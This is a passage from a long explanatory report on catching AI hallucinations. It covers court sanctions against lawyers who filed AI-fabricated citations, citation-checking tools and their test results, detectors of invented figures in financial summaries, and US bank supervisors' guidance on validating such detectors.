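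Feldman broke Rule 11 by failing to read the cases, but that alone would not have ended the lawsuit. A default judgment decides a case against one side without a ruling on the merits, and Failla called it an extraordinary step. Before entering one, she had to find that Feldman had acted in bad faith. To show bad faith, it was enough that he knew his way of using AI was very likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had.

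His own excuses helped to establish this. After the reply brief, Feldman (2025) defended himself to the court in *Response to Letter Regarding My Reply Brief*, writing that paid search services do not turn up wrong Westlaw citations and often return a similar case name instead of the intended one. But he had already told MacMull in June that his tools could not verify Westlaw citations, so he had no reason to be reassured when they didn't flag a wrong one.

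Besides bad faith, Failla weighed the harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether Feldman had corrected his mistakes, and whether he was likely to repeat them. The court and the other parties had spent considerable resources investigating his filings, and he had offered no convincing plan for doing better. Failla gave the most weight to the pattern, because the second and third filings came after explicit warnings about the first.

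Feldman's lack of candour made matters worse. In June he falsely told MacMull that he had already notified the court of the errors, and he later falsely told Failla that he had acknowledged them immediately. He twice asked MacMull to go over his corrected brief, and at the hearing he repeatedly failed to answer direct questions. He gave Failla no reason to think he would change, which a judge would need before settling for a lighter penalty.

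A case from the same court suggests how much the repetition mattered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that Tricia Lindsay filed two briefs with fabricated citations and never explained where they came from. Lindsay's stated practice was to check every citation by hand, but the judge said that could not have happened here because a manual check would have exposed each fake instantly. The penalty was $2,500, and Lindsay's evasive explanation did not make the client lose the lawsuit. The comparison is rough because a different judge decided Lindsay's case.

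The opinion blames Feldman, not Affable, for the false citations. Affable still lost because American law generally binds people to the acts of the lawyers they choose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work, an amount reduced to account for his limited means as a solo practitioner.

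### Why the case does not measure the tools

The *Flycatcher* opinion does not show that vLex or Paxton AI cannot detect invented cases. Everything it reports about the use of these programs comes from Feldman, whom the judge largely disbelieved, and it describes no logs or test results. Feldman may have used the programs as he said, asked them to check something other than whether the cases existed, ignored their flags, or never run them at all.

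Even a truthful account would leave out how many invented cases the draft contained before the check, which is needed to judge how well the programs worked. If the draft contained 14 and all 14 survived, the programs caught none, but if it contained 28, they caught half. Court opinions are also a skewed sample of such checks, because judges don't write about false citations that a program caught before the brief was filed.

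### Three checks without a record of cases

Feldman described three automated checks in a row. How much they could have achieved depends on what the programs consulted, and the opinion doesn't state whether any of them looked anything up in an authoritative record of court decisions.

A citation invented by a language model has the names of two parties, a volume and page number, a court and a year, all in the right format, so the text alone doesn't distinguish it from a real one. A program that can't consult a record of real cases can check only whether the citation looks plausible, and invented ones usually do. A second program without such a record has no more information than the first.

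Some invented citations look odd, so such a check may be of some use. The table applies hypothetical pass rates to the 14 invented cases and 46 others in Feldman's brief.

| Check | Real cases passed | Invented cases passed | Invented share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| One plausibility check | 95% | 90% | 22% |
| Three plausibility checks with unrelated errors | 86% | 73% | 21% |
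| One search of a near-complete record | 99% | 2% | 0.6% |

In three plausibility checks, the programs would catch about four of the 14 invented cases and wrongly flag six or seven real ones. A single search of the record would catch nearly all of the invented cases and flag hardly any real ones.

The third row is too favorable because it assumes that the programs make unrelated errors, and language models often make the same ones. If all three programs accepted exactly the same citations, adding the second and third would leave the share at 22%.

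A California case comes closer to testing this. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, describes how Amir Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, which come from three other companies. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were still fabricated. If each of the three later programs had independently caught half of the false quotations, one in eight would have survived, so the draft would have had to contain about 168 for 21 to remain. The programs far more likely caught few or none, though nobody has reported what Mostafavi asked them to do.

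Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. That goes too far, since an AI program with access to the right record could do it. But the program also has to ask the record the right question, as the false citation in Feldman's reply brief shows. He cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, at two places in the law reports, for a point about section 349 of New York's General Business Law. Several reasonable-looking searches would have come back positive:

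| Question put to the record | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a decision at the first place cited? | Yes, a criminal appeal |
| Is there a decision at the second? | Yes, a dispute over rules for pet stores |
| Is there a case with nearly this name? | Yes, somewhere else |
| Is the named case at either place cited? | No |
| Does the case with nearly this name discuss section 349? | No |

Any number of programs would have passed the citation if they had checked only the first three questions. Answering the fourth would have revealed that the citation was false. The fifth can be answered only by a person or program that reads the case.

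An incomplete record causes a different problem. If a database lacks many unpublished decisions, a failed search can mean either that the case was invented or that the database doesn't include it. A lawyer who knows this may get used to dismissing the warning. A second program that searches the same database will fail on the same cases, but one that searches the court's own files can settle some of them. Further checks are worth running when each adds evidence the earlier ones lacked.

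Instead of reading the unpublished case, Feldman looked for other decisions that cited it. Judge Failla had no objection to doing this in addition to reading the case, but on its own it shows only what another court thought the case said. Feldman could have read the cases themselves at a bar association library that offered public access to Westlaw and its competitor Lexis, but he told Failla that he had not had time to go.

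## Citation-checking tools and the duty to check in court

A citation checker is an error detector that compares the citations in a legal document with a record of court decisions. It can try to verify that the cited case exists, that the quoted words appear in it, and that the case supports the lawyer's point, with each check harder than the last. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* defines fabricated authority to include nearly the same three kinds of error, as well as invented facts about the lawsuit itself. A checker can't detect invented facts by searching past decisions, because the evidence needed to check them is in the lawsuit's own file.

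### Existence, quotation and support

A citation checker tests whether a case exists by searching a database for the name, volume, page, court and year in the citation. It raises a false alarm when a real case isn't in the database. For example, a checker that searched only the printed law reports would flag *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 ruling by the federal court in Oregon on fake citations, because lawyers cite the case by its Westlaw number. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, treats absence from Westlaw and Lexis as a good sign that a case may be fake, but advises lawyers to check the court's docket, its list of filings in the lawsuit, to be sure.

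A checker can also miss an invented case, especially if it relies on a language model instead of searching a record. When McLaren and Rowe asked several AI models about a case that did not exist, some identified it as fictitious and others generated convincing descriptions of it. A lawyer in another Oregon case reported that Google's AI search would confirm many of his fabricated cases as real, according to the tracker Legal AI Governance.

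Finding a cited case doesn't prove that a quotation from it is real. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer who was challenging a drug offender's sentence. The trial judge had applied a sentencing increase because of the offender's leadership role. Howe's brief attributed the words "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient" to *United States v. Washington*, a real case that doesn't contain them. The same was true of a quotation attributed to *United States v. Anthony*. A check that only confirmed the cases exist would have passed both citations, as it would have passed Feldman's misquoted cases.

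Catching such errors requires the full text of each decision. Even then, a program that looks for an exact match may wrongly flag an accurate quotation if the lawyer has properly marked an omission or used brackets to show a change in capitalization.

Howe's brief also misstated what both courts had decided. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a similar sentencing increase, when the court had upheld it. The error about *Anthony* would be harder for a checker to catch. That court did vacate an increase, as the brief said, but because of a counting rule that had nothing to do with Howe's client. The defendant had even conceded that he was a supervisor. A program that checked only whether the court had vacated the increase would have passed the citation.

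Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls an answer "misgrounded" if it describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. The institute suggests that such citations may do more harm than invented cases, which is plausible because a lookup that only confirms the source exists would not catch them.

Some false statements about a decision don't contradict it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides 3,396 claims for testing AI models. Some add plausible details that are missing from the decision, such as the length of a defendant's sentence, and others say that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses. A checker has to detect that the support is missing, but if it is too strict, it will also flag cases that support a point by fair inference, much as the AI judges of medical summaries rejected legitimate clinical inferences.

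### An independent test, but not of the commercial products

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the commercial citation checkers. The closest evidence concerns general-purpose AI models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 legal excerpts. They took 1,000 from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts before AI drafting became common, and planted errors in them. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what cases had decided, which the researchers checked against Westlaw.

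The best result came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, when it could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before answering. It caught 82.8% of the false citations, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching.

| Error | Share caught by GPT-5 with searching |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
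| The quotation does not match the text | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Liu and colleagues say the model did poorly on page numbers because free databases often omit the official pagination. The model did about as well at judging whether a case supports a point as at checking quotations, although judging support should be harder. Planted misstatements may be easier to detect than a partly true one like Howe's use of *Anthony*.

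The model also found more than ten mistakes by the original human authors. One brief gave the volume number of a real case as 216 instead of 276. A flag can therefore be correct even when the cited case is real, and a lawyer can fix the error quickly by looking up the case by name.

According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind the test, 1,107 of the test set's 4,499 citations were false, a base rate of 25% that the researchers chose for balance. Most briefs have a far lower error rate, so a larger share of a checker's flags in them would be false alarms.

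### How suppliers describe their checkers

Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, a guide for lawyers choosing a checker, lists seven products. They do not all attempt the same checks:

| Product | What it is meant to check |
|---|---|
| CaseRead | Whether cited cases are invented |
| CiteSentinel | Whether cited cases are valid |
| LawDroid CiteCheck AI | Whether cases are valid, using public databases |
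| GroundTruth | Whether legal text matches public records and court documents |
| Beyond Assure | Whether citations are invented, and whether a case fits the text around it |
| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Whether citations are invented, words misquoted or decisions misstated |
| Clearbrief | Whether citations to cases and to the lawsuit's own evidence are accurate |

A lawyer who bought one of the simpler products could easily mistake "this case exists" for "this citation is correct". The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* reports that CiteSentinel's developers are still working on a feature to check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

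Suppliers of these tools told the Daily Record that they want to "provide a safeguard", not to replace lawyers. Brent Britton, a co-founder of CiteSentinel, says he would read every word of an AI draft before anyone else saw it. Although the suppliers call it a safeguard, a checker used this way is a diagnostic aid.

Jackie Schafer, the founder of Clearbrief, argues that lawyers should use a rules-based checker because it cannot hallucinate. Such a program can't make up a case, but it can fail to find a real one or approve a real one that the brief misuses. Black calls a well-chosen checker a "necessary insurance policy" and writes that taking the time to choose one ensures that a lawyer's filings will always withstand a judge's scrutiny. No published test supports this claim, and the simpler products don't run the checks that Howe's citations would have failed.

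### How much checking the filing lawyer must do

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organization of American lawyers, addressed AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from a company that sells legal data, the amount of verification the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. But lawyers who use AI output in court must review it carefully to avoid making false statements to the court. The flexible standard might justify a light check of an AI system's ideas for an argument, but it offers little support for filing a brief without reading the cited sources.

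The Sixth Circuit was stricter in *Farris*. It required lawyers to "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation" they present, whatever tools they use. Howe's draft had come from CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw, and the judges warned that using a trusted supplier does not remove the risk. They also faulted him for leaving supervision of the AI's work to his staff. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

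*Parade of Horribles*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, reports that in *Couvrette*, Judge Mark Clarke stressed an obvious solution to fake citations, which was to check them with a reliable service. The lawyers had not used a conventional citator, an index that shows whether a case exists and whether later decisions have undermined it.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a family winery filed three briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A citator would have exposed all 15 cases, but it would have missed the seven quotations attributed to real cases. Even a checker that caught 82.6% of false quotations, as GPT-5 did, would have caught all seven only about one time in four, assuming its misses were unrelated. The advice to use a reliable service therefore makes sense as a minimum, but lawyers would still need to read the cases they cite.

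*Couvrette* is also an example of how a lawyer should not respond to a flag. The defendants identified two of the fake cases in April 2025 (Thiele, 2026, *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, eventually filed amended briefs that removed false citations and quotations but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up (ABA Journal, *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*). When a citation turns out to be fake, the lawyer has to find out whether any real case supports the statement, and withdraw it if none does.

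Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined Brigandi $15,500. He also ordered Brigandi and the plaintiffs' local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, to pay $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees. Murphy's share was 15%, although he had not signed the briefs. According to Vaquill AI, Clarke wrote that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to verify a lead lawyer's citations, but that Murphy had chosen to exercise no oversight at all. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026.

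The Hennepin County District Court in Minnesota discussed an automated citation checker in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025). The lawyer Frederic Knaak had filed an AI-drafted brief without checking any of its citations, and several of the cases did not exist. Judge Laurie Miller discovered the fakes when she looked up the key cases to read them. She pointed out that Westlaw sells a tool, Quick Check, that quickly lists the authorities in an uploaded brief. She had not used it herself and wrote that she did not endorse it "as a substitute for traditional citation checks". But she took its availability as evidence that lawyers can check citations efficiently, which weakened any excuse for not doing so. Knaak had to pay $1,000 and give five presentations on the dangers of AI in legal work.

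### What judges expect of the other side

Miller also criticized the opposing lawyer, John Braun, who had not looked up the cases in Knaak's brief because he thought he had the winning argument. He did win, but Miller wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and that lawyers must do a basic check of their opponents' citations. She did not penalize him, because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

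Two months earlier, the California Court of Appeal (2025) had ruled on the brief that Amir Mostafavi ran through four AI systems. Mostafavi admitted that he had not read the improved version before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 but awarded his opponents no legal fees, because they had not reported the fabricated citations and apparently learned of them only from the court's order.

The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a later California case, a dispute between former partners over a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases. The other side's lawyer didn't notice and repeated them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on the fake cases was an error, but held that the man whose lawyer had drafted the order had lost the right to complain about it. Two lawyers and a judge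 all let the same citations through, so adding more reviewers helps little if each assumes that someone else has checked.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that penalizing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". His objection has some merit, because the certification under Rule 11 covers what a lawyer files, not what the opponent files. The courts in *Nuvola* and the two California cases respected that distinction and did not fine the lawyers who failed to notice an opponent's fakes, but those lawyers' clients could lose money or an argument on appeal.

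Courts have divided over whether to make the offending side pay an opponent's legal fees. Barago's survey suggests that the results depend largely on who found the errors:

| Case | Who found the errors | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon, 2026 | The opponent | Just over $8,000 |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, Arizona, 2026 | The opponent | Awarded |
| *Support Community v. MPH International*, California, 2025 | The opponent | Awarded |
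| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (Mostafavi's case), California, 2025 | The court | Refused |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, New York, 2026 | Two other defendants | Refused to a third |

In the New York case, the third defendant's reply had not mentioned the fake cases, and there was no evidence of how many hours the lawyer had spent on them. The courts therefore disagree less than the outcomes suggest. They award costs for checking that was actually done, and a lawyer who wants to recover those costs needs to record the time spent.

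An opposing party can be a better check than a second program, because it gains from finding an error and may know the relevant cases well. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man suing the government noticed that a federal prosecutor's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented court decisions. The judge confirmed these errors, which could not have been found just by looking up case names.

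In his market research, Britton asked fellow lawyers about a citation checker, and almost all said they didn't need one for their own briefs but would use it on their opponents'. If both sides rely on the same checker, however, they will miss the same errors, and most of the benefit of having an opponent read the brief will disappear.

Courts also have reason to want help. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases with AI-induced errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Liu and colleagues propose that courts try screening documents automatically when they arrive, so that clerks spend less time chasing fake cases. If judges and opponents then stopped reading the citations that passed, they would be relying on the screen to catch false ones, and at GPT-5's rate in the test it would miss about one in six.

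### Why a false alarm costs less in law than in medicine

When a checker flags a citation, a lawyer with access to Westlaw can usually find out within minutes whether the case exists and contains the quotation. The lawyer has to open the case anyway, so a false alarm adds very little work. A flagged brain scan is harder to check because the radiologist has no record in which to look up the right answer. A colleague may be just as unsure about a faint shadow, and the hospital may need another scan.

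A miss can be far more expensive than a false alarm if the lawyer relies on the checker. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour takes five minutes to look up a flagged citation, which costs about $33. Clarke's fine was $500 for each nonexistent case. Elkan's rule for setting thresholds then implies that a checker should flag any citation with at least a 6% chance of being fake. The full penalty in *Couvrette* was $110,204 for 23 false cases and quotations, or about $4,800 each, which lowers the threshold to 0.7%.

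This calculation assumes that the court discovers every fake, and it leaves out the harm to clients and the courts. Vaquill AI reports that Clarke added the defendants' fees to the fine partly because a lawyer who knew the price of each fake case might reason this way and decide that it was worth paying.

The advantage over medicine is smaller when the question is whether a case supports a point. The text of the case is available, but competent lawyers can disagree about what it means, and resolving a flag may take an hour of reading. The advantage is also smaller for people who represent themselves without access to Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues note that many American opinions are available only behind those paywalls, so such a person might have no way of knowing whether a flagged case is real, even when a law firm could find out in five minutes. They contrast this with Canada, where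 the free database CanLII covers most court opinions and judges can reasonably expect everyone to check that a case exists.

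## A detector of wrong figures in financial text

A program can check a figure in a financial summary by searching the company's accounts for it, much as it can look up a legal citation. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that success depends heavily on how the figure is expressed. Their detector caught nearly all invented amounts with a currency sign, but only about half of the other numerical errors.

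The primary models were the original Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and versions of it with extra training on financial text. Each model summarized 80 excerpts from American companies' annual reports and 160 synthetic texts. Half of these 240 texts contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money, so any such amount in their summaries was invented.

The extra training made the summaries more fluent and much less accurate. One excerpt, from NVIDIA, gave data-centre revenue growth of 142% but no amounts. A specially trained model's summary included revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the excerpt.

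### Three levels of error

Li and Liu sort numerical errors by how difficult they are to detect:

| Level | Example | How the detector looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency amounts | "USD 1.3 billion" | Finds numbers next to a currency symbol or code |
| 2. Bare amounts | "3.3 billion" | Extracts amounts without a currency and looks for them in the source |
| 3. Claims in words | "maintained stable debt levels" | Finds set phrases about trends and states, then looks for the key word in the source |

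At every level, the statement counts as an error only if the source does not support it. Unsupported percentages belong to the third level.

The third check only looks for a claim's key word anywhere in the source, so "revenue increased" would pass if the source said only that costs increased. If the source contains amounts, the detector also flags a verbal claim only if it has already flagged an amount in the same summary. An invented claim that debt was stable would then pass if it were the summary's only error.

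### How the detector compared with human annotators

Two annotators independently labelled summaries of 50 of the texts, following written guidelines. Li and Liu compared the detector's results with the labels both annotators agreed on. They counted summaries rather than individual figures, so a summary with five invented amounts counted the same as a summary with one.

| | Currency amounts | Bare amounts | Claims in words |
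|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| False negatives (misses) | 1 | 34 | 16 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| True negatives | 47 | 51 | 66 |
| Sensitivity | 98.9% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Precision | 92.6% | 95.1% | 67.9% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Disputed summaries, dropped | 8 | 24 | 40 |

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed closely on currency amounts and much less on claims in words.

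The precision figures depend on a very high base rate of errors. In the currency column, 88 of 142 summaries contained an error, because most of them came from models that constantly invented figures. The detector looks worse when applied to the original model, which was far more reliable. On 40 real excerpts that contained amounts, it flagged currency amounts in 14 of the original model's summaries. Li and Liu inspected these by hand and found no errors. The model had copied the amounts correctly, but in a format that triggered the detector.

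### Why the missed bare amounts cluster

The detector missed 34 (46.6%) of the summaries with an invented bare amount. Li and Liu attribute these misses to the difficulty of matching amounts to a source, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 32 of the 34 source texts contained no amounts. A very simple rule could catch those 32 cases by flagging any amount in a summary whose source has none.

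The detector's overall results suggest that its design misses errors in summaries of texts without amounts. It did not flag a bare amount in any of the three main models' 360 summaries of such texts. If that also holds for the annotated sample, all 39 correct flags came from texts with amounts, where the detector missed only two errors. Its overall sensitivity of 53% would then be an average of about 95% on texts with amounts and zero on texts without them.

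The misses may also matter less than the rate suggests. The annotators often disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" should count as a separate bare-amount error. Where both counted it, the detector may have flagged the figure as a currency amount but missed it as a bare amount. Li and Liu don't report how many of the 34 misses were like this, so it is unclear how many invented amounts would have reached a reader unflagged.

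### What the disputed cases hide

The comparison leaves out every summary on which the annotators disagreed. These made up 5% of the total for currency amounts, 16% for bare amounts and 27% for claims in words. The published counts don't show what the detector did with them, but they do set limits on how much the results could change:

| | Currency amounts | Bare amounts | Claims in words |
|---|---|---|---|
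| Reported sensitivity | 99% | 53% | 54% |
| Possible range with disputed cases | 91–99% | 40–65% | 25–79% |
| Reported precision | 93% | 95% | 68% |
| Possible range with disputed cases | 85–93% | 60–97% | 28–87% |

The lowest sensitivity figure applies if every disputed summary contained an error the detector missed, and the lowest precision figure applies if every one was a false alarm. Neither extreme is likely, but leaving out the disputed summaries probably makes the detector look better than it is. Most disputes over claims in words were about the original model's faithful paraphrases, which also caused eight of the detector's nine false alarms at that level. Disputes over bare amounts were concentrated in real annual reports that contained amounts, the texts most like an analyst's own material.

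A dispute may not mean that one annotator made a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. The argument over "USD 3.3 billion" is an example. A third annotator could break the tie, but a clearer rule about double counting would be more useful.

Researchers can at least report the detector's agreement with individual annotators alongside the annotators' agreement with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) does this for an AI judge of chatbot replies. On most labels, when two people agreed, the judge gave the same answer in 84% to 96% of cases. On one difficult label, the judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, but the kappa between two humans was only 0.54, so much of the difficulty lay in the label itself. The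 same is probably true of Li and Liu's claims in words. The miss rate of 45.7% is less exact than it looks because people agree so poorly about what an error is.

### What a clean verdict means in a report with 100 figures

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos from company filings. An automated check found that the filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. People reviewed 200 of these flags and confirmed 188. The paper leaves blanks where the results for claims marked "verified" should be, so the share of errors that the check missed is unknown.

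The next table shows how many of the two errors Li and Liu's detector would miss if all 100 figures were of one kind. It assumes that the rates for whole summaries also apply to single figures and that missing one error does not change the chance of missing the other.

| Kind of figure | Errors left unflagged, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| Currency amounts | 0.02 | 2% |
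| Bare amounts, all texts | 0.93 | 71% |
| Bare amounts, source contains amounts | 0.10 | 10% |
| Claims in words | 0.91 | 71% |

The absence of a flag on a currency amount is strong evidence that the model didn't invent it, although a test with 88 errors can't rule out a true miss rate of about 6%. An unflagged bare amount is probably in the source if the report draws on accounts full of amounts, but if the source has none, every amount in the report is invented and the detector may pass them all. Readers should assume that unflagged claims in words could easily contain errors.

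The detector would also flag about 13 of the 98 correct figures if they were currency amounts, four if they were bare amounts and 12 if they were claims in words.

Even an amount that appears in the source can be wrong in context. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies papers written by AI research agents, warns that checking only whether a value is present will pass a real number attached to the wrong thing. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) describe a financial assistant that answered a question about NVIDIA with figures for another chipmaker, AMD. Its validator approved the figures because they matched the assistant's own notes.

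Rajpurohit and colleagues then altered one figure in the evidence given to a language model. Checking against that evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking against the original passage caught 77%. A financial checker therefore needs the company's filing, not just the extract that the primary model used.

Some errors contain no figure. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a memo said that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. One agent, Codex, made 132 false statements of this kind. A program that checks only figures would miss all of them.

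### Other financial detectors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, tried to solve the problem by using a different check for each of six types of claim. For a profit margin, for instance, the program finds the revenue and cost figures and repeats the calculation. On 1,200 question-and-answer examples, the detector had a precision of 92.7% and a sensitivity of 90.2%, which implies that it missed 9.8% of the errors. (The paper's error analysis gives 8.6% for misses and 6.1% for false positives, without explaining the difference.)

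The detector caught every error in a test of 200 claims about calculated figures, while a general-purpose checker caught 57%. But when a wrong value was within 5% of the right one, the detector's sensitivity fell to 71.4%. About half of its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately". Guo and colleagues recommend that a person verify every numerical claim when small errors could have material consequences.

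Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, tested general-purpose models as detectors on 808 Korean financial dialogues, half of them with a planted error:

| Detector | Errors missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.2% | 52.0% |

Newer models now outperform all three. Llama missed the fewest errors because it flagged almost everything, and its precision was barely above the base rate of 50%. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, larger ones missed fewer wrong numbers but were still poor at detecting misused financial terms.

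Cho and colleagues also examined errors from a financial chatbot in real use. Only 22 of 224 confirmed hallucinations were wrong numbers, so even a perfect detector of wrong figures would have missed about nine-tenths of them. The most common hallucinations were invented details (73) and answers to questions that the retrieved documents could not support (65).

An overall accuracy score can hide differences in how well a detector catches each type of error. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested an AI detector on answers about American company filings and measured an accuracy of 80.2%. It missed 6.8% of numerical errors but 38.2% of reasoning errors. About 89% of the answers in the test were wrong, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored higher. A revised version reached 95.6%, but its instructions allowed it to compare each answer with the correct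 one, which a real user wouldn't have.

### Can one program be both a safeguard and an aid?

A bank can set a different rule for each kind of figure. For example, it could let analysts skip unflagged currency amounts but require them to check every bare amount and every claim in words. The program would then be a safeguard for currency amounts and a diagnostic aid for everything else.

Li and Liu's results support this division only for invented currency amounts. Their test does not show how often the detector would catch a real amount from the wrong year or company. Before letting analysts skip any amounts, the bank would need to plant such errors in its own reports and measure how many the detector misses. It should also send flagged summaries to a person instead of blocking them automatically, because the detector flagged about a third of the original model's sound summaries of real excerpts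 that contained amounts.

When the detector flags a bare amount, the flag is worth investigating, but unflagged amounts still need checking. The flags would be less reliable in ordinary use. If only 5% of summaries contained an invented bare amount, the detector's precision would fall from 95% to about 43%. The detector is at best a weak aid for checking claims in words.

The reader also has to be able to see the division. If the program puts one green mark on the whole report, an analyst may trust the bare amounts and the claims in words because the detector checks currency amounts well. It would be better to mark each figure separately and to label a figure "not checked" if the program has no working test for it. That label would currently apply to bare amounts in summaries of texts that contain no amounts. A rule that flagged every amount in such a summary would make these errors among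 the easiest to catch.

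## Bank supervisors on validating AI checks

Before a bank lets analysts skip the figures that a detector has passed, it needs evidence that the detector works on the bank's own reports. Bank supervisors have long published advice on testing models. American agencies revised theirs in April 2026 and left out generative AI, so their advice covers some error detectors but not a language model that checks another language model. Hong Kong's supervisor has encouraged banks to test this kind of checking, but the results reported so far show very little about how well the checkers work.

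### Which detectors the American guidance covers

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It covers model risk, the potential for financial harm when a bank acts on a model's output. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

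The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other kinds of AI in scope.

The agencies have not classified any particular error detector, but the definition suggests where some of those described earlier would fall if a bank used them:

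| Detector | How it reaches a verdict | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Advani's detector of false success | A statistical classifier weighs words in the transcript | Yes |
| HALT | A small neural network reads another model's probabilities | Probably |
| CARE's judge, GPT-5-mini | A generative language model rates each sentence | No |
| Li and Liu's figure checker | Fixed rules search for numbers and phrases | Probably not |

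The first two detectors check generative AI, which the guidance does not cover. A bank that applied the guidance only where required would therefore validate the detectors but not the system that writes the reports.

Whether the guidance covers a detector has little to do with how much testing it needs. Li and Liu's fixed rules missed almost half of the summaries with an invented bare amount, and a bank would want to know that before relying on them. The agencies partly acknowledge this problem by saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

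SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the detectors it covers. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

### Applying the guidance to an error detector

The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need technical knowledge, independence and enough standing in the bank to be heard. For an error detector, people who neither built nor bought it should run the tests with planted errors. If they find it unreliable on some kind of figure, they must be able to make analysts check those figures themselves. A manager who has already promised savings from shorter reviews would be a poor choice. A second language model would be too, because it could help write test cases but has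 no standing to change anything.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can test a credit model by waiting to see who defaults, but it can test an error detector only if someone checks whether the outputs were wrong. If the bank records only what analysts did with the flags, it can calculate the detector's precision but not its sensitivity. Using analysts' ordinary corrections as the record of errors doesn't solve this, because analysts may check less carefully when there is no flag. The errors they overlook would then count as correct outputs, and the detector would look better the more they relied on it.

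A good result can also go out of date. Ongoing monitoring tests whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A bank with an error detector would also have to test it when the primary model changes, as CARE's need for recalibration showed. The number of flags is easy to track but ambiguous. A sudden drop might mean that the primary model has improved, or that it now makes mistakes the detector doesn't recognize. The bank can find out which by having people check a fresh sample of outputs.

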